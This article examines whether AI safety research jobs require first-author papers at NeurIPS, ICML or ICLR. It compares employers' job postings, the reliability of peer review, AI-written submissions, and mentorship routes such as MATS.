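# First-author papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as a hiring requirement for AI safety researchers

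## What the job postings ask for

AI safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable AI models and at several non-profit organisations. Some of these employers require papers at the main machine learning conferences, while others count such papers as a plus or leave them out of the job posting. Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that have no connection with any conference.

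### Conferences, authors and forums

NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are the three largest general conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Researchers in the field publish mainly at conferences, so a peer-reviewed paper in the main programme of one of these three, called a "top-venue paper", has roughly the standing of an article in a leading journal in other sciences.

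The conferences choose papers by peer review. Several researchers with relevant expertise read and assess each finished paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reviews. At ICML the area chair judges how much the paper adds to earlier work and recommends acceptance or rejection. The process takes months. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September. About one paper in four is accepted. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or about 27%.

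Acceptance means that a few competent reviewers thought the work was sound and new enough. It doesn't guarantee that the result will hold up or that the paper matters to safety at all. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported rising concern about a flood of submissions "that do not necessarily advance the field", a problem that generative AI tools make worse.

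Workshop papers and preprints carry less weight than main conference papers. A workshop paper is shorter, gets a lighter review, and is presented at a one-day event alongside a conference. A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv.

In machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, though two or more people may share first authorship. Someone in the middle of a list of ten may have run half the experiments or contributed very little, and a reader cannot tell which from the list. An employer who requires first-author papers is therefore asking for evidence that the applicant has carried a project, which is a much stricter requirement than having publications.

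LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a related site just for alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers comment and vote on posts, but no editor accepts or rejects them on scientific grounds. Authors can publish a post the day they finish it. A post may get closer criticism than a conference paper does, or it may get none.

### How employers phrase a condition

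Job postings usually list minimum and preferred qualifications separately. Applicants must, at least officially, have every minimum qualification. Preferred qualifications count in an applicant's favour but are not required. Some employers instead write a single list under a heading such as "You might be a good fit if you". The items in it describe the person the employer has in mind, and they are less strict than minimum qualifications even when the wording is exacting.

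Traditionally, a research scientist sets the research questions and a research engineer builds and runs the experiments. Several safety teams now hire for both jobs through one posting, so job titles are less useful than they once were.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the widest range of publication requirements within one employer. Its posting for *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) lists at least one publication as a minimum qualification. The job is to build safety into Gemini, the company's family of models, during post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of data.

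Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness*, posted around March 2026, has stricter requirements than the senior staff post but lower pay. The job concerns models that handle images and video as well as text. A copy of the posting from June requires both a PhD and a strong record at top conferences, for a base salary of $147,000 to $211,000; the senior staff post starts at $262,000. Knowledge of the subject is a less firm requirement. The posting lists awareness of alignment and safety as an optional advantage, although its opening paragraph describes it as required.

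Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026), a job in Zurich, requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience, and significant experience of post-training language models. It lists a publication record at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML as one of eight advantages, along with "strong experimental taste". Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* (2026) has a preferred qualification that can be met with a PhD, equivalent practical experience, or papers at suitable venues.

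Other safety teams in the company do not ask for papers. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), a posting for work on detecting and stopping misaligned AI agents, does not mention publications in either list of qualifications, and a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience is enough. However, the minimum list includes experience in "a frontier AI research and development environment" and experience in the risks of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. A student can write a paper at a university, but only a small number of organisations can provide that kind of experience, so this posting may well be the harder of the two for a newcomer to satisfy.

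Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026), a London posting dated 23 July, has three minimum requirements: a bachelor's degree or equivalent, three years in software development or machine learning, and experience working with research teams. Experience of applied safety research is a preferred qualification, with no mention of publication. The US version, dated 14 August, has the same minimum and preferred qualifications. The job is on a team that works on catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most tasks. The team describes openings for both research scientists and software engineers, depending on background, so the lack of a publication requirement doesn't just reflect a job meant for engineers. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight* (2026) also doesn't include papers in its minimum requirements.

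So Google DeepMind has no company-wide rule, and an applicant who generalizes from one of its postings will probably be wrong about the others.

### Other employers

Meta is stricter. A March 2026 copy of its *AI Research Scientist* posting for the Safety Alignment team lists a PhD and peer-reviewed conference publications as separate minimum qualifications, along with three years of industry research and experience as a technical lead. The posting accepts "equivalent practical experience" in place of a bachelor's degree but lists no alternative to the PhD. A January 2025 Meta posting, *AI Research Scientist, Generative AI Red Teaming*, for people who attack models to find their weaknesses, also had a PhD and experience of publishing as minimum qualifications.

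OpenAI's requirements are much looser. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a strong research record can consist of publications, open-source projects or important internal work, and a higher degree is "nice to have but not required". The posting for *Researcher, Alignment Science* has no line about degrees or papers, although the job includes producing publishable research. It instead lists technical problem solving, with competitive programming and mathematics contests as examples.

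Anthropic's corresponding job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, falls between these. Anthropic lists experience of writing papers under "Strong candidates may also", while the main list has only "some experience contributing to empirical AI research projects". A person can contribute to a project without writing the paper, and the project may not produce one. Anthropic waives formal credentials in one part of the posting but requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience in another. This copy of the posting dates from January 2026, and Anthropic was still advertising the job on 6 March, at higher pay.

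In early December, Scale, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had a posting on its website for a *Research Scientist, AI Safety and Alignment*. The company ideally wanted applicants with a record of published machine learning research, particularly in safety and alignment. In November, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, preferred applicants for its alignment and preparedness group to have strong publications, open-source contributions or a record of putting research into practice.

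FAR.AI is a non-profit research institute whose staff publish at all three conferences, but its *Research Scientist* posting lists no publication requirement. The posting includes a PhD or several years of research experience among the things an applicant "may have". The institute tests applicants with a 72-minute programming assessment, interviews and a paid work trial. FAR.AI kept the same criteria in August.

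### First authorship

Employers very rarely mention author order. Meta does in a posting for research scientists at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which lists "First-authored publications at peer-reviewed conferences" under "Requirements". The job involves general AI agents and products, not safety. The posting accepts a bachelor's degree still in progress, so the first-authored papers screen candidates as a PhD does in other postings. This text comes from a job board's shortened copy, which has a single list of conditions, and Meta's original may have separated minimum from preferred qualifications. Meta's posting for its Safety Alignment team doesn't mention author order.

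The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, was the only safety employer to mention first-author papers. Its posting for a *Senior Research Scientist*, which appeared around 31 March 2026, listed a PhD, five or more years of related research and "many first-authored work at top venues" among the signs of a good fit. That is about as demanding as a publication criterion gets, though it was not a formal minimum qualification.

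In another copy of the same job posting, which a listings site last recorded on 25 April, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set a much lower bar. It asked for one co-authored paper at a top conference, would consider workshop papers, and accepted research contributions at a leading AI lab as an alternative. The duties and pay had not changed. A copy from 16 April still has the older text. On the job board Built In, an 11-day-old CAIS listing has the first-author requirement, but a two-month-old one does not. Most likely, CAIS rewrote the criteria in April and the job boards updated at different times. Such a large change within weeks suggests that the first version described an ideal candidate more than a minimum requirement, though a shortage of applicants who met it would explain the change equally well.

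The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) continued to ask only for co-authorship in later postings. A July copy of its *Research Engineer* posting repeats the line asking for one paper. Its *Research Engineer/Scientist* posting, from about mid-July, asks for "multiple" papers, though the job pays less than the senior one.

### The postings compared

Sixteen safety postings from eight employers are listed below. One posting appears in two versions, and Meta's general research posting is included for comparison. "Fit" means the item comes from a list that describes a suitable applicant without separating minimum from preferred qualifications.

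| Employer | Job or team | Date | Wording on publications | Status | Author order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety Post-Training, senior staff | 10 June 2026 | "One or more scientific publications" | Minimum | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness | About March 2026 | "Strong publication record in top machine learning conferences" | Minimum | Not mentioned |
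| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety, Zurich | 7 May 2026 | "Track record of publications at NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML" | Preferred | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Mitigations, engineer | 18 June 2026 | "or publications at venues", as an alternative to a PhD | Preferred | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Loss of Control | 15 June 2026 | None | Absent | Not mentioned |
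| Google DeepMind | ASAT, research engineer | July and August 2026 | None | Absent | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Safety Alignment | Copy of March 2026 | "Publications at peer-reviewed conferences" | Minimum | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Misalignment Research | Undated | "publications, open-source projects, or high-impact internal work" | Fit | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Alignment Science | Undated | None | Absent | Not mentioned |
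| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Copy of January 2026 | "experience authoring research papers" | Preferred | Not mentioned |
| Scale | AI Safety and Alignment | December 2026 | "A track record of published research in machine learning" | Preferred | Not mentioned |
| ByteDance | Seed Alignment & Preparedness | Copy of November 2026 | "Strong publications", or open-source or applied work | Preferred | Not mentioned |
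| Center for AI Safety | Senior Research Scientist, first version | About 31 March 2026 | "many first-authored work at top venues" | Fit | First author |
| Center for AI Safety | Senior Research Scientist, later version | By 25 April 2026 | "co-authored at least one paper", or work at a leading lab | Fit | Co-author is enough |
| Center for AI Safety | Research Engineer | Copy of July 2026 | "co-authored at least one paper", or work at a leading lab | Fit | Co-author is enough |
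| Center for AI Safety | Research Engineer/Scientist | About July 2026 | "co-authored multiple papers", or work at a leading lab | Fit | Co-author is enough |
| FAR.AI | Research Scientist | April and August 2026 | None; "PhD or several years research experience" | Absent | Not mentioned |
| Meta | General research, not safety | Copy of May 2026 | "First-authored publications at peer-reviewed conferences" | Minimum | First author |

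Three of the sixteen safety postings make publications a minimum qualification. Nine list them as a preference or a sign of fit, often with an alternative, and four don't mention them. One posting mentions first authorship, in a version that CAIS soon replaced.

The sample includes only postings that could still be found online, six of them from Google DeepMind, so these proportions are not estimates for the whole job market. The Google, Meta and CAIS texts are job-board copies, which can lag behind the employer's own page, as the CAIS case shows. Only Scale's and ByteDance's postings can be firmly dated to the last months of 2026. Some safety team may well require first-authored papers, but an applicant has no reason to assume that a team does unless it has said so in writing.

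### Reading one posting line by line

The Gemini Safety Post-Training job lists three minimum qualifications, each on its own line. The first is a PhD in computer science or a related field, "or equivalent practical experience". This alternative applies to the degree, so someone with a bachelor's degree who has spent years training models can meet the requirement.

The second is six years of experience in machine learning algorithms and language modelling. Google DeepMind does not say whether years spent on a doctorate count.

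The third is the publication line, which has no "or equivalent." Taken literally, it excludes an engineer with ten years at a leading AI company and no paper, however good the work was. But one paper is enough, the applicant can be its fifth author, and the subject need not be safety. The three big conferences and CVPR, the main computer vision conference, follow an "e.g.", so they are only examples, and journals count too. A forum post does not fit the wording, and neither does a preprint that no conference or journal has accepted. It is unclear whether a workshop paper counts, so an applicant could reasonably ask the recruiter.

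The five preferred qualifications cover experience in safety and alignment, turning research into a product, deploying AI agents, designing evaluations, and technical work across a language model's whole development. None concerns publications. Going by the text alone, a second or third paper adds nothing to an application, and the months spent on one would be better spent on almost any of the five.

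Five days earlier, on 5 June, Google DeepMind's posting had the same three minimum qualifications but an entirely different preferred list, with items on shipping post-training systems and leading teams across departments. This suggests that the preferred items carry less weight, so an applicant who lacks one has little reason to hold back. Lacking the paper is a stronger reason, since the posting does not invite people who miss a minimum qualification to apply. Anthropic and Scale both encourage people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification.

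## How hiring teams weigh papers against forum posts

A job posting sets out who may apply. Someone at the company then chooses between the applicants, at first from their CVs and the work listed on them. Papers and forum posts help with that choice in different ways.

A first-author paper at a top venue is easy to use because expert reviewers have already judged it, so the person reading the CV doesn't need to understand it. NeurIPS hides the authors' names from its reviewers, so the decision should not depend on whom the applicant knows. The applicant has also finished a project, which means getting results, writing them up by a deadline and answering objections. A paper is much weaker evidence that its first author can choose a good problem, since a supervisor may have chosen the problem, and the subject may have nothing to do with safety.

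A forum post can be better evidence on those last points. Authors usually pick their own subjects, and a reader who knows the field can see whether they understand earlier work, how they reason about questions that nobody has made precise, and how they respond to criticism in the comments. But a recruiter who hires for the whole company may never have heard of the Alignment Forum, and has no acceptance decision to rely on. Votes are a poor substitute because people vote for posts for many reasons. A post is therefore most useful when a member of the safety team reads the application early.

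### What teams say about selection

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which Rohin Shah leads, told applicants that even research scientists didn't need a PhD if they could demonstrate comparable research skill. Shah had expressed a similar view in *FAQ* (2021), his career advice for alignment researchers, where he wrote that people who lead research usually have a PhD but that several had got there through their research contributions instead.

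ASAT also said in 2025 that it did not expect applicants to have read hundreds of papers and posts about alignment. It wanted them to understand the basic reasons for working on the problem and to be able to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet. For example, an interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", meaning act to influence how training changes it. The question has no agreed answer, and the team wanted to see how people approached it. Writing a good forum post requires much the same skill, while writing a conference paper that improves a score on an established benchmark may not require it at all.

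Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe the team's current criteria in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. They especially want mission alignment, agency and teamwork. By mission alignment they mean accepting that artificial general intelligence might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. Publications are not among the criteria, and some roles don't call for an experienced researcher.

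Applicants send a CV and, ideally, a note with one paragraph on why they would fit and one on why they want to work with the team. A person reads the notes, and the team asks applicants to write bluntly. Those who pass have a short screening interview, designed so that practice doesn't help much. Fairly few go on to about four remote interviews on a range of topics, and very few reach the last stage, which matches people to teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. Applicants may use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, in all the engineering interviews, and the team expects most people who don't use them to fail.

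Papers and posts probably matter most at the first of these stages. Farquhar and Shah say that mission alignment is especially hard to judge from a CV, and they ask people with no relevant job experience to explain why they want to move into the field. A thoughtful post about how developers might lose control of an AI system helps a hiring team judge this, while an excellent paper on image compression does not. Two honest paragraphs in the note might help nearly as much and take only an afternoon to write.

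For some applicants, the team has better evidence than papers or forum posts, because a team member supervised their research and knows who had the idea and who fixed the broken experiment. About ten members of ASAT did substantial mentoring outside the company in the year before the 2025 hiring round, supervising roughly 50 researchers who produced about 25 papers.

Anthropic encourages informal work the most explicitly. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company tells people who have done interesting independent research, "written a thoughtful blog post" or contributed to open-source software to put it at the top of their resume. About half of its technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no previous experience in machine learning. The company advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and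 have as much say in its direction. Engineers are authors on all of its papers, often as first author. First authorship at Anthropic is therefore open to people hired as engineers and doesn't mark someone as a research scientist.

Anthropic doesn't say how much a blog post counts next to a paper, and "independent research" could itself be a paper. Neither Anthropic nor ASAT gives an example of someone it hired because of a forum post. Applicants can safely conclude that these teams will look at such work, but it may not be enough to get them hired.

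Demand has also moved away from papers and towards engineering. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Rohin Shah said that his team at Google DeepMind mostly knew what it needed to do, and that the harder part was getting it done. The company has to produce a single Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to speaking many languages, and a change that improves safety can make the model worse at any of the others. Over the previous year or two, the team had therefore come to need more software engineering relative to machine learning research. It wanted more people who would carry out the obvious idea, and fewer who wanted to find the best one and "write a cool research paper about it".

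Shah did not dismiss research ability. Someone who adds a safety measure to Gemini also has to build a test of whether it works and avoid tuning the measure to the test, which takes research taste. But his account gives a good programmer with no papers a reason to apply to ASAT now rather than spend a year on a publication first. That is consistent with the team's engineering postings, which don't mention papers. Shah was speaking about his own team, and other safety teams may have different needs.

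### The dispute over publishing

Alignment researchers have disagreed for years about whether they should write for conferences. In 2023 David Krueger, an alignment researcher in a university computer science department, urged people outside academia to write their work up properly and try to publish it at machine learning venues. He had heard people object that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He replied that they were missing people they didn't know, including some with valuable expertise, at a time when machine learning researchers were starting to take the risks of AI seriously. If they didn't know how to write papers, they could learn or hire someone to help. If they lacked the time or motivation, he thought funders should make grants depend on producing work that outsiders could read. He also suspected that staying out of journals and conferences protected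 researchers from competition, because newcomers had to talk to them.

Several people replied that the work was already public and that the real reason for not submitting it to conferences was the effort involved. The fullest reply came from a researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment and had published no peer-reviewed papers on it in two years of full-time work. This researcher argued that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would cut the time left for research by half or more and could distort the choice of what to work on. Machine learning researchers read blog posts, so a post without alignment jargon might reach as many of them as a paper would, with a fraction of the effort. An author who wants something formal to cite can post a preprint. Other commenters said that comments arrive much faster than reviews and that anyone can read them, while experts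 mostly discuss journal articles in private.

Krueger's side has the stronger argument about careers, at least for people who are starting out. The neuroscience researcher had a PhD and wrote directly to scientists to ask for feedback. Another participant, who writes for both forums and journals, called this unusually proactive and thought that people early in their careers would struggle to be taken seriously without some record that outsiders can read. One machine learning group's reaction to forum posts supports this, since they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Even the neuroscience researcher, while criticizing papers, agreed that jobs, grants and status come more from visible signs of progress than from progress itself, which gives job applicants a reason to write a paper.

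How much more a paper counts than a forum post depends on the employer. A forum post can't meet a minimum qualification that calls for a publication, but ASAT and Anthropic are much closer to the view that publications shouldn't be required.

The exchange leaves much more doubt about whether papers are better for the science. Krueger's supporters said that forum authors often repeat work they haven't heard of, or leave gaps that a reviewer would find at once. His critics said that academics chase fashionable topics and split one result into several papers, because their careers depend on how many they publish. Both complaints are plausible but rest on personal experience. The neuroscience researcher believed that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than would have if the same effort had gone into journal papers, but nobody can check this.

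When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah named the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a non-profit. AI control means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Shah credited the concepts, especially the distinction between trusted and untrusted models, and a first paper that worked out how to compare the safety and usefulness of different protocols. His answer counts in favour of writing ideas up carefully and testing them, but it is little evidence about peer review, since he didn't mention whether a conference had accepted the paper.

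People on both sides of the dispute liked preprints, which require some of the discipline of a paper without the wait for reviews. Preprints may well be the best compromise for the science, but they work less well in a job application because they lack the outside judgement that makes an accepted paper convenient for a recruiter.

### How reliable acceptance is

Conference peer review is noisy, and NeurIPS has measured the noise twice. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of all submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

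*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment, run by the chairs of the 2021 conference. The chairs copied a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, none of whom knew about the experiment. Of the 882 papers analyzed, both committees accepted 99, only one accepted 203, and both rejected 462. The authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing the first reviews.

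The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of them the other committee rejected the paper. If NeurIPS had run the process again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

If a second committee reviewed the same papers, it would accept about 49% of those the first committee accepted and about 15% of those it rejected. An employer can therefore treat acceptance as real evidence of quality, but a single rejection as only weak evidence against a paper. When two applicants have equally good papers, one paper can easily be accepted and the other rejected, so if a job posting requires one publication, luck decides which applicant meets the requirement.

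NeurIPS gives a small share of accepted papers an oral presentation or a "spotlight", but these honours are weaker evidence of a paper's quality than their rarity suggests. When two committees reviewed the same submissions in the 2021 experiment, one chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, and they agreed on only three.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how the 2014 submissions had fared after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but significant (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure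 of value, and a correlation is harder to detect among papers that have all passed the same cut. Still, the two former chairs warned against judging researchers by their number of top conference papers. They were most concerned about people early in their careers, whose short records depend heavily on a few decisions.

Both experiments took place before the recent surge in submissions. ICML received almost four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2023. Growth alone may not make decisions more arbitrary, since submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two experiments and disagreement hardly changed. Reviewers may miss errors whatever the size of the conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had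 inserted. An employer who cares whether a result is correct should have someone read the paper.

### AI-written papers and reviews

AI now does part of the work on both sides of peer review, which changes what an employer can infer from an acceptance. On the reviewers' side, the change seems small. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, a negligible difference. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, but 91.5% of the other group used one, so the two groups still behaved very differently.

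*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, that AI wrote about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that AI systems should not yet write reviews, partly because an acceptance can change someone's career. But when AAAI, another large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, authors and committee members preferred these to the human reviews for technical accuracy, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). If human reviewers miss most planted errors, some automated checking could make acceptance a better signal.

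AI-written submissions are the bigger problem. ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 papers, according to a social media post by the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026). Some were plainly unfinished. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Nihar Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions containing placeholders or notes about missing results. One had a table with the note "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Shah found similar notes in arXiv preprints, but he stresses that they don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

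Reviewers seem to filter out the most obvious cases of AI-written papers. *Science or Slop?* (2026) reports that ICLR rejected most of the 2026 submissions with the highest shares of AI-written text. *MELD* (2026), which presents another detector, sorted ICLR submissions into ten groups by how AI-like their abstracts were. Acceptance rates were about the same in nine groups and lower only in the most AI-like one. Moderate use of AI in writing therefore doesn't appear to hurt a paper's chances. But these detectors measure the style of the text, so they can't show who designed the experiments.

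Many weak submissions can also make acceptance easier for other papers. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 serious submissions and accepts 25%, or 2,500. If another 5,000 hopeless papers arrive and the rate stays the same, it accepts 3,750. If reviewers reject all the hopeless ones, a serious paper's chance rises from 25% to 37.5%. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that people could exploit this deliberately, and finds that AI-like text is more common, and rising faster, among papers that NeurIPS and ICLR did not accept. The real effect is probably smaller than in the example. But NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2021, at nearly the same rate, so having a paper there is less rare than the steady percentage suggests.

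The most important change for hiring is that employers can no longer fairly assume a paper's first author did most of the work, because an AI system may have done much of it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports an early test in which researchers submitted three fully AI-generated papers to an ICLR workshop. One scored well enough for acceptance, though the team judged that none was good enough for the main conference. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and workshop papers in particular are now weak evidence of a person's own ability. Google's Paper Assistant Tool also gives ordinary authors automated feedback before they submit. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of ICML survey respondents with experimental results had run new experiments because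 of it. Such feedback improves papers but makes them weaker evidence of how careful an author is without help.

Forum posts have the same weakness and no reviewers to catch the worst cases. The simplest check on either a paper or a post is to ask the applicant about it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) that an editor at TMLR, a machine learning journal, had asked authors basic questions about their own papers, such as what problem the paper addresses, what a particular symbol stands for, and which part of the text supports a claim in the abstract. They could not answer. Anyone who did the work can answer such questions without preparation, so an interviewer can check this in a few minutes.

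## Deciding whether a paper is worth the time

A main conference paper can easily take most of a year from first draft to decision, and some applicants would do better to spend that time on something else. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career guide, gives different advice to people who want to lead research, work as engineers, do a PhD or work on theory. It adds that publications "look good whatever path you end up going down", which is true, but a year of good engineering also looks good.

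### What each goal calls for

Someone who wants to lead research, proposing projects and directing a team, will probably need a PhD or some years as a contributor first. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, and its main benefit is practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda. Some leads started as contributors, and at some large labs the two roles are increasingly hard to distinguish. A first-author paper helps on either route because it shows that the person has already had main responsibility for a project.

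PhD applicants have the clearest need for papers. 80,000 Hours says that getting into a top-20 machine learning programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Applicants therefore need to lead only a small project, and can get the conference paper by helping with someone else's. Joining a research group that publishes regularly is usually the quickest way to get both papers, and it also leads to the references from professors that PhD programmes want. This may mean a year or two as a research assistant, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it takes a fair bit of luck. It refers readers to a guide by Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, on where and how to apply.

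Research engineers gain the least from a paper. 80,000 Hours passes on two rough tests from people who hire them. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview someone who could, with a few weeks' work, write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. AI coding agents have made both tests much easier to pass, so they no longer set the bar at the right level, but they do show that these teams cared whether a person could build things. An engineer can demonstrate that by posting replication code online, without any new result.

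There are fewer jobs in theoretical and conceptual work, and papers at the three big conferences are a poorer guide to who gets them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, said in 2023 that it was open to people with no research background. It looked for people who had original ideas on open problems, experience with algorithms or proofs, and broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and who had thought about alignment for a long time. A forum post can show most of this. Academic jobs in theory still require papers, but 80,000 Hours points to two specialist theory conferences, COLT and FOCS.

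Parts of the guide are old. Its estimate of about 300 people in the field dates from 2022 and its salary figure from 2020, and 80,000 Hours calls its own longer review of machine learning PhDs outdated. The PhD threshold has probably risen, since the conferences now accept many more papers and more applicants will have a paper at one of them. 80,000 Hours thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s, which it saw as a reason against spending years on a PhD. But it advised readers not to worry much about the delay, because personal fit matters more, forecasts are very uncertain, and students can do useful work during the degree. Many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner, which makes a degree of four to six years riskier, although a student can drop out fairly easily if it seems close.

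### What MATS alumni did

In the MATS mentorship programme, early-career researchers, called fellows, do alignment projects under established researchers. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 research papers.

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post (45%). Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. One wrote that the skills and the workshop paper from MATS "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment".

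A survey from the third quarter of 2025 gives similar figures, but they need some caution because they come from an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's own website. MATS had 123 replies, and the analysis breaks down 106 of them by cohort. Of those 106 respondents, about 68 (64%) had published since the programme, and about 35 (a third) had a paper at a top-tier conference. The analysis is inconsistent about how many worked at AI safety organisations. Its summary gives 50% to 80% or more across cohorts, and its table gives higher figures. In both cases, many alumni were working in safety without a top-tier paper.

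Neither survey shows how publishing affects a career, because MATS selects people who were likely to do well anyway. MATS reports accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, from the same unsigned analysis, found that in the two latest cohorts it covered, the score for an applicant's existing publication record contributed most to predicting later publication. So alumni who publish after MATS had often published before it, and employers might have wanted them without the new paper.

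Successful alumni are also more likely to reply to the surveys, which adds a second selection effect. All the alumni had a mentor, whose recommendation may have got them the job whether or not a paper came out. A fair test would compare people of similar ability, with similar mentors, whose papers were accepted or rejected for reasons unrelated to quality. Conference decisions near the cut-off are random enough to allow this comparison, if somebody followed the authors' careers.

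*Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* summarises 23 interviews MATS held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they were wary of hiring mistakes. They gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, and considered this much richer evidence than credentials, interviews "or even publications". Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

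MATS has an interest in this finding because it advertises access to such colleagues as part of its program, and it describes the report as a synthesis of impressions. The finding is still plausible, because an author list shows little about who did the work. An applicant would therefore probably gain more from three months on a joint project with a respected safety researcher than from three months alone on a paper, even if the joint project never leads to a conference paper.

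MATS (2026) suggests that people who mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal" reconsider applying. But at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that more than 60% of its fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

### Writing a paper with a mentor

A mentored programme such as MATS can provide both a paper and a reference. Applications for its summer 2027 programme, which runs from 1 June to 20 August, open on 17 December. MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 for computing, free housing and help with visas. The initial application takes a few hours, and applicants for experimental work may later face a coding assessment of three to five hours. MATS encourages people to reapply and routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times.

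Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a paper. MATS says that more than 80% of the fellows who apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months get one. Fellows supervised by Anthropic researchers often receive further funding and mentoring to finish their projects, which MATS says usually leads to a first-author or joint first-author paper. Someone who starts in June 2027 might therefore submit to a conference that autumn or winter and get a decision in 2028.

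Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour), selects people by a sample of their research. For one round, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a problem of their choice and send a write-up with a summary. About 32 of them would then do five weeks of paid exploration, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects would then write a paper under supervision. A good forum post is close to what applicants produce in the first stage, so writing one is useful practice.

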